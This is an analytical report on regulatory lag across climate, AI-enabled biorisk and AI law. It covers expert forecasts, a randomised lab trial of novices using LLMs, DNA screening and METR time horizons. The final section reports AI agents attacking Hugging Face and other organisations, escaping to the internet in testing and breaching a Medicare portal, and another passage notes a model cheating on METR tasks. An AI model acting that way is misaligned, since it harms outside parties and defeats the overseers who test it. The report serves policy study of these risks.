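The contrast is less sharp than that, because some of the apparent progress on emissions is also a correction to earlier assumptions. The gap between RCP 8.5 and the new medium scenario is 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues argue that a fairer starting point is the average of the baseline scenarios, about 3.5°C, which makes the real improvement about 0.7°C. The other 1.0°C comes from having treated a worst case as the expected one. Even the 0.7°C is uncertain, since nobody can observe what would have happened if governments and companies had done nothing. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows national policies,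 lowered its own warming projection from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

Corrections affect UNEP's yearly figures too. Its projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, and Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of that year's improvement to a change in UNEP's method. This year's projections are worse than last year's, partly because of revised estimates of past emissions, according to UN News' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026).

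Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists put the chance of extreme warming at 10% in 2010 and put it at 3% now, but that on today's evidence the 2010 estimate should have been 5%. Policy and technology then lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, and the other 5 points of the decline came from better knowledge. A new technology that added 2 points of risk would cancel everything policy and technology had achieved, although the total, now 5%, would still be half the 2010 estimate. The current total is enough for deciding what to worry about today, but judging whether risk management is keeping up with new dangers requires leaving out the 5 points, since they came from correcting the estimate rather than reducing the risk.

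### Damage at lower temperatures

Lower temperatures would offer little reassurance if each degree did more harm than scientists used to think. The IPCC groups climate dangers under five "reasons for concern": threatened ecosystems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and abrupt changes such as the collapse of ice sheets. Hausfather and colleagues report that the IPCC now rates the risk in all five as higher at any given level of warming than it used to. They conclude that nobody can rule out the worst predicted impacts just because the highest emissions have become implausible.

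This effect would cancel the gain if damage arrived at around 0.6°C less warming than scientists once expected. Hausfather and colleagues compare the middle of the old baselines to the new high scenario. A bell curve fitted to the upper half of that scenario's range gives a roughly 15% chance that warming reaches 4°C by 2100. In the medium scenario, they put that chance at about 2%, and the same kind of curve suggests a 15% chance of passing about 3.4°C. Damage once expected at 4°C would therefore be as likely now as it was before if it arrived at 3.4°C.

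Much smaller shifts matter too. If the same damage arrived at 3.7°C, its chance would be 5%, more than double the 2% for 4°C.

A shift of 0.6°C is quite possible for coral reefs and heatwaves, so the objection is a good reason to doubt that total expected damage has fallen as much as the temperature projections have. It is a weaker reason to doubt that catastrophic risk has fallen. The world could lose its coral reefs, which would be terrible, without coming near the deaths of a tenth of humanity, the threshold that Stauffer and colleagues use. Abrupt changes in ice sheets or ocean circulation could more plausibly contribute to a disaster on that scale, probably through famine or war.

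But the evidence for this last step is the weakest. No society has lived through 4°C of warming, and researchers cannot reliably estimate the chance of civilisational collapse at a given temperature. There is good evidence that extreme warming has become less likely, but concluding that catastrophe has too requires assuming that scientists have not badly underestimated the effects of the remaining warming.

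### Why total climate risk is still rising

The research organisation RAND found in its global catastrophic risk assessment for the US government that total climate risk will probably rise over the next decade. This is compatible with a fall in the risk of extreme warming, because RAND's finding compares the next ten years with today and covers climate harm in general. The claim about extreme warming concerns only the worst outcomes, and compares scientists' current expectations for 2100 with their expectations ten or fifteen years ago.

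Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so slower growth in emissions still means more warming. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. IPS's *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) notes that 2024 was the hottest year on record, at 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels. The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to averages over decades, so a single year above it is not a breach, but UNEP now considers a breach "imminent and unavoidable".

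In the best path UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about a 50% chance of success. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%. This path would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, which UNEP is not sure is possible.

Even on this path, the next few decades will be hotter than the present. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, cited this year's deadly floods, heatwaves and wildfires as examples of the harm that grows with every fraction of a degree. UNEP warns that each additional year above 1.5°C makes irreversible changes more likely, including the release of carbon from thawing permafrost, which would add to the warming.

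### Regulation, cheap technology and the US reversal

Hausfather and colleagues decline to say how much of the 0.7°C came from regulation and how much from cheaper clean technology, because government policy helped make the technology cheap. Bell Labs did early work on solar cells in the 1950s, and the US Department of Energy helped develop and commercialise them in the 1970s. Germany and Japan subsidised solar panels in the 1990s, which brought costs down as production grew, and enormous Chinese investment later cut them much further. Hausfather and colleagues think projected emissions would probably still have fallen without the Paris Agreement as solar costs fell.

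Most of that solar history, though, consists of research money, subsidies and industrial investment. Very little of it is regulation, meaning rules that forbid or limit a harm. Such rules have also helped, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. So the regulatory lag on climate has still not ended worldwide, more than thirty years after governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992.

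The risk of extreme warming fell even though regulation was slow, in good part because two disruptive technologies, solar and wind power, have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made since 2015 predicted. This is evidence against the view that technology always makes catastrophic risk harder to manage.

Governments can still undo some of the gain. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Hausfather and colleagues write that the Trump administration supports rolling back climate policy, restricts new clean energy projects and requires coal plants to stay open despite their high costs. In *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, Apelblat (2026) calls the country an outlier among industrialised nations because its emissions have risen so much under Trump.

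The effect on the projections has been modest so far. The *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reports that the US withdrawal would cancel 0.1°C of that year's 0.3°C improvement. Another 0.1°C was due to the change in method, which left only about 0.1°C. In 2026 the projected warming if countries fully deliver their national pledges rose to 2.6°C, from 2.3 to 2.5°C the year before. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the UNEP assessment, blames the worse outlook mainly on the American policy reversals. New pledges from other countries since the previous assessment made almost no difference.

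If many other governments followed the United States and clean technology also improved more slowly, the world could end up near the high scenario. The chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 would then rise from about 2% back to roughly 15%, cancelling most of the gains from policy and technology. Reversing policy alone would probably do less damage, because solar panels and batteries stay cheap after a government leaves a treaty, although that government can still tax them or refuse permits for projects that would use them.

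## AI, biotechnology and the risk of a human-caused epidemic

Cheap solar and wind power made extreme warming less likely even though climate rules came late. Safeguards matter much more in biology, because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. AI is making that knowledge easier to get. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and suggest why an experiment failed.

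A human-caused epidemic could start with an attack or with a laboratory accident. Biological attacks have been too rare for researchers to estimate the risk from past cases alone. They rely on surveys of experts, laboratory experiments and models, which give different impressions of how much AI has changed the risk.

### The 2025 forecasts

The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The generalists had strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups then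 gave new forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI reached a stated ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some other abilities raised the forecast by about as much. The generalists gave similar answers, although superforecasters had mostly put biological risks lower than experts did in a 2022 tournament, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

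The institute also asked how much safeguards could reduce the risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median forecast for that scenario was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with a package of measures. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, describes the package. Governments would require the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. Companies would protect these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

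| Scenario (median expert) | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year, but the experts forecast it only for 2028. On these numbers, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, leaving a net increase of 0.1 percentage points in the annual risk.

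None of this is an estimate of global catastrophic risk. Covid-19 killed at least 60 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would, and an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill 8,000 times as many. Any catastrophic epidemic would also kill more than 100,000 people, so the two risks are related, but they need not rise at the same rate. If AI mostly helps novices, it may lead to more of the smaller epidemics but very few additional catastrophic ones.

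### What a delay costs

Suppose AI gives half of non-experts the ability to make influenza virus at the start of a decade. If safeguards are already in force, the ten-year risk is 3.9%. It rises to 5.6% if they take two years to arrive and 8.0% if they take five. Each year of regulatory lag adds about 0.85 percentage points, almost as much as AI would add over the whole decade if the safeguards were in force from the start.

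In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the virology test to OpenAI's o3 model, and it matched the top team. In the survey only months earlier, most of the experts had expected AI to reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. AI had probably also reached a second ability from the list, answering long questions about biological threats well.

Taken at face value, this means that the risk for 2028 is about 1.5%, five times the baseline, and that governments lost at least five years they might have used to prepare. That reading depends on whether a high test score makes an epidemic more likely. The experts estimated the risk if AI passed the test, without claiming that passing would cause the increase. An expert who expected AI to pass in 2035 might reasonably take an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing faster at everything, including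 skills that matter more for an attack than answering questions.

### The Active Site trial

Making a virus takes physical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether LLMs could give beginners that skill. The researchers' nonprofit, Active Site, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The LLM group had the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

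Participants had 39 sessions of four hours to complete five tasks. Three core tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the materials were low-risk and the virus could not reproduce on its own. The researchers provided equipment and goals but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The success rates below are mostly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

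| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with LLMs and five without them completed all the core tasks, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

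The trial was much better at ruling out a huge effect than a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Still, it was far larger than earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer. One of those, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab.

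The trial is also a limited guide to a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined person could practise for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the most harm that the best models could do.

### How the trial changed the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

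The respondents also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The results surprised most of them, but such a small change makes sense if they already thought that novices with chatbots were only a small part of the danger.

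The first of these figures, 0.3%, is evidence against the 1.5% forecast. This survey took place months after o3 passed the virology test, so if a pass raised the risk to 1.5%, well-informed people should have given a figure near that, especially since this survey defined an outbreak more broadly. The respondents were not the people who made the earlier forecast, and some may not have heard about o3's score. But the trial is also evidence against the forecast, because o3 was one of the models that failed to help novices complete the core tasks. The high test score seems to have been a poor guide to the danger in 2025.

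Actual laboratory success would be a better guide. Respondents raised their median outbreak forecast to 0.7% when asked to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. The forecast rose to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. This is very close to the earlier study's forecast of 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, although the tasks differ.

They did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

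### Newer models

Those forecasts may be too low, because the LLMs of 2025 often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely at a computer. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who got that far had asked for the right materials. The reviewers found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and that 12 of those 29 succeeded.

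So a lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the trial seemed to show. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, raising the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have been better in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

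Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the evidence is more than a year behind the technology. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, considers this lag hard to avoid because the trial took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. The trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes a new trial about every six months.

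Faster lawmaking would not fix the regulatory lag caused by the time trials take. A government that waits for a trial to find a danger will get results about AI models that companies have already replaced.

Written tests are quicker, but they are less informative after 2025 because models already beat most experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's latest flagship model was highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. That is mildly reassuring about the pace of change in late 2026, but it does not establish how much the larger improvement since mid-2025 would help a beginner.

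Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection. Automation could weaken it further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures, and Turner points out that the work did not show novices could do anything dangerous with it.

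Teams of experts probably matter more than novices for the largest catastrophes, because they start with the skills that the trial's participants lacked. METR notes that studies of whether AI helps such teams with new designs would be much harder to run.

### GovAI's staged model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the AI policy research group GovAI, considers only epidemics that one person or a very small group starts on purpose. It leaves out accidents and attacks by governments. Righetti was also a senior author on the Active Site trial.

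The model calculates the annual risk of such an event by multiplying five quantities: the number of people at different levels of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic. Multiplying that risk by the estimated deaths per epidemic gives the expected deaths.

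Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helped attackers plan. In this scenario, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes people with less training are much less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated that the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

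Splitting the risk into stages makes it easier to see what each protection does. Safeguards on AI models limit how many people could make a virus, DNA screening stops some of those who try, and vaccines reduce deaths. Separating the stages also helps experts who disagree find out which stage they differ on.

Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure, the one with AI, runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI. The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate because so few have. The scenario also assumes AI far more capable than the Active Site trial found. In that trial, the models of mid-2025 did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks, which were easier than making influenza virus.

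### AI safeguards and DNA screening

The experts' 0.4% forecast assumed that all the safeguards were in force. As of December 2026, most are voluntary or missing.

AI companies largely decide for themselves how to restrict biological questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its Claude Fable 5 model to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The filters had stopped too many harmless questions, and the company kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. This may well have been the right decision, since a filter that obstructs ordinary research also delays cures. But because companies can make such changes on their own, a less careful one could go further.

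The following month Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company intervened although no law required it to. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, observe that safeguards are also hard to design when nobody knows how some AI systems will act.

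The package also required the most advanced models to stay proprietary. Developers continue to release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a trial shows that a proprietary model is dangerous, its owner can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules have the same problem. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that very few of these tools have safeguards, and that users can undo some of them after release.

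Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. Screening does not depend on controlling software, so it protects against people who got their knowledge from any source, including an open-weight model or a textbook.

Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not. The United States introduced a screening framework in 2024 that applied only to federally funded research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must still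 approve it.

In September 2026 Gounder still saw gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the United States require checks on all but the shortest DNA orders, including those from private buyers, and make companies report customers who fail them. CSIS adds that lists of known threats will probably miss some future threats that AI makes possible, so screening software will need regular updates even if the law catches up.

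DNA screening is a clear case of regulatory lag. The lag is odd because screening is cheap compared with most safeguards, much of the industry already does it, and experts have recommended it for years.

### Preparedness since Covid-19

Societies can also make up for a higher chance of an epidemic by making epidemics less deadly. If the annual chance rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths would stay the same only if the average epidemic killed 80% fewer people. If safeguards limited the rise to 0.4%, a 25% reduction would be enough.

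Vaccines are the most obvious way to achieve this. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than eleven months later, faster than for any previous new disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Official Covid-19 deaths passed 100,000 after about 90 days, so even a vaccine developed that quickly would have come too late to prevent an epidemic of the size in the forecasts. But it could have saved a large share of the millions who died afterwards.

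The United States has moved in the other direction. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The first Covid-19 vaccine that Britain authorised used this technology. Earlier that year the department had announced 10,000 job cuts, including about 2,400 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although it later brought some people back. These cuts weaken the response to natural epidemics as well as human-caused ones.

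Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every week, an outbreak found four weeks sooner is one-sixteenth of the size. Ordinary tests each detect a particular disease. Laboratories can now also find unexpected pathogens by reading all the genetic material in a sewage sample, though few places do this routinely.

AI may help here. In October 2026 Britain set up a laboratory to use it to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing power and access to their models. The laboratory is too new to have results, but it is a good example of the differential development that Bostrom recommends, because it uses the technology behind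 the new danger for defence.

International rules have improved a little. Amended health regulations that took effect in September 2025 created a new alert level, the pandemic emergency. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but countries could not sign it until they settled an annex on the most disputed part, which is how they share samples of dangerous pathogens and what share of the resulting vaccines they get in return. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it, which usually takes years. The United States has left the World Health Organization and is not taking part.

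The agreement mainly covers responding to pandemics and preventing natural ones. The main treaty on deliberate attacks is still the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors to check that countries comply.

### Mirror life

Scientists have asked for limits on mirror life before anyone can create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms.

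In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. If so, mirror bacteria could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants, causing a global catastrophe far beyond the 100,000 deaths in the forecasts.

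The evidence is indirect because no mirror cell exists to study. Some critics doubt that a mirror cell could find enough to eat, since most nutrients have the wrong form. The scientists who gave the warning thought building one would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves and stopped.

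Scientists and policymakers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits on mirror-life research. Limits are hard to set because individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make long-lasting drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. A rule covering every mirror molecule would block that research, but one covering only finished cells might leave most of the preparatory work legal. Restraint is voluntary so far. No industry depends on mirror cells yet, and Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control at this stage. Governments may have ten years to write a binding rule before anyone can make a mirror cell.

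## AI regulation and the speed of AI development

Companies began selling general-purpose AI while legislators were still working out what to regulate. Governments therefore missed the chance to write rules before the technology was created, a chance they still have with mirror life. How far the law has fallen behind AI depends a good deal on the date from which the delay is measured.

### The timeline of AI law

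The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators had to add such rules to the unfinished law.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but took effect in stages. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* dates the first bans to February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models to August 2025. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes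 and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's duties on high-risk uses are due to start even later. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) listed August 2026 as their starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

In the United States, the states were the first to legislate on catastrophic AI risks. A California senator introduced a bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report the most serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

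Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. For now, companies share their most advanced models with the government before release under a voluntary framework, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* traces to a White House executive order.

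The table sets some of these dates beside the length of task that a leading model of the time could complete.

| Date | Law | Model and task length |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | EU legislators debate rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4: 4 minutes |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | GPT-4o: 5 minutes |
| February 2025 | First EU bans begin | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1 hour |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5: 3.6 hours |
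| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the EU duties | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, or far more |
| November 2026 | Still no federal law in the United States | GPT-6 Astra: about a work week |

### Doublings in one legislative cycle

The task lengths come from METR, which gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length here is a measure of difficulty, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

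METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 and every 131 days from 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 110 days.

Computing power has grown more slowly. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

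The number of doublings in a legislative cycle is the length of the cycle divided by the doubling time:

n = L / d

L was 1,929 days, a little over five years, from the Commission's proposal to the start of its enforcement powers. At the nine-month pace, new computing power would have doubled seven times in that period, a 130-fold increase, though this applies Epoch's figure to earlier years that it does not cover. Task length would have doubled 9.8 times at the 196-day pace, a 900-fold increase. With the 196-day pace through 2022 and the 131-day pace after that, it would have doubled about 13 times, a 9,000-fold increase.

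California was much quicker. Its first bill and SB 53 together took 694 days, long enough for 2.5 doublings of new computing power and 5.3 of task length. A legislature can evidently cut the number of doublings by more than half by writing a shorter law. Even so, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need 18 months after it passes, which is enough time for five doublings of task length at the latest pace.

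These counts all start from a bill, but regulatory lag starts only when a technology can cause the harm. In April 2021 no AI model could break into a company's network by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a small, weakly defended practice network. The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that no model beat this network until April 2026. The Commission gained its powers four months later. Measured from April 2026, Europe was only about one doubling late, provided that the AI Act covers such attacks.

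### Why twice the capability is not twice the risk

The measured task length for a single model can be very uncertain. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek (2026). The gap is 4.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the latest pace. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

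The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3.

Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Difficulty rises steadily beyond half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

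The link between capability and risk is even weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. AI could double attackers' capabilities, but if defenders used it to fix half of the vulnerabilities, the risk would not change.

Risk can also grow much faster than capability. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, describes the UK institute's simulation "The Last Ones" as a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has the same chance of failing at every step and that one failure ends the attack. With a 10% failure rate, it completes all 32 steps 3.4% of the time. Halving the failure rate to 5% raises that to 19.4%, a nearly sixfold increase. Two more halvings raise it to 44.5% and then 66.9%, so the last one multiplies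 the chance of success by only about 1.5. How much the same improvement raises the risk therefore depends on the agent's starting failure rate.

Some evidence suggests that the danger to ordinary people has not grown as fast as AI models' capabilities. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is good evidence about everyday crime, but it is of little use for judging catastrophic risk because a poll cannot detect an attack that is very rare and very large.

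### What constrained AI companies in 2026

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In July, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, as Fortune (2026) had reported earlier. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September.

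No law prevented any of this. Computer-crime statutes usually depend on intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent breaks in without instructions. SB 53 requires reports mainly of incidents that involve death or injury, so it probably doesn't cover a hack that hurts nobody. The EU duties already applied to both companies, but the Commission could not yet enforce them when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

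In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

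The case may fail because of an exemption for research. Both companies' models attacked outsiders during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers attacks at that stage. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the Act does not cover them, Europe's lag on this harm is indefinite rather than four months. OpenAI released two more flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, between the July attack and the earliest likely date for a formal case.

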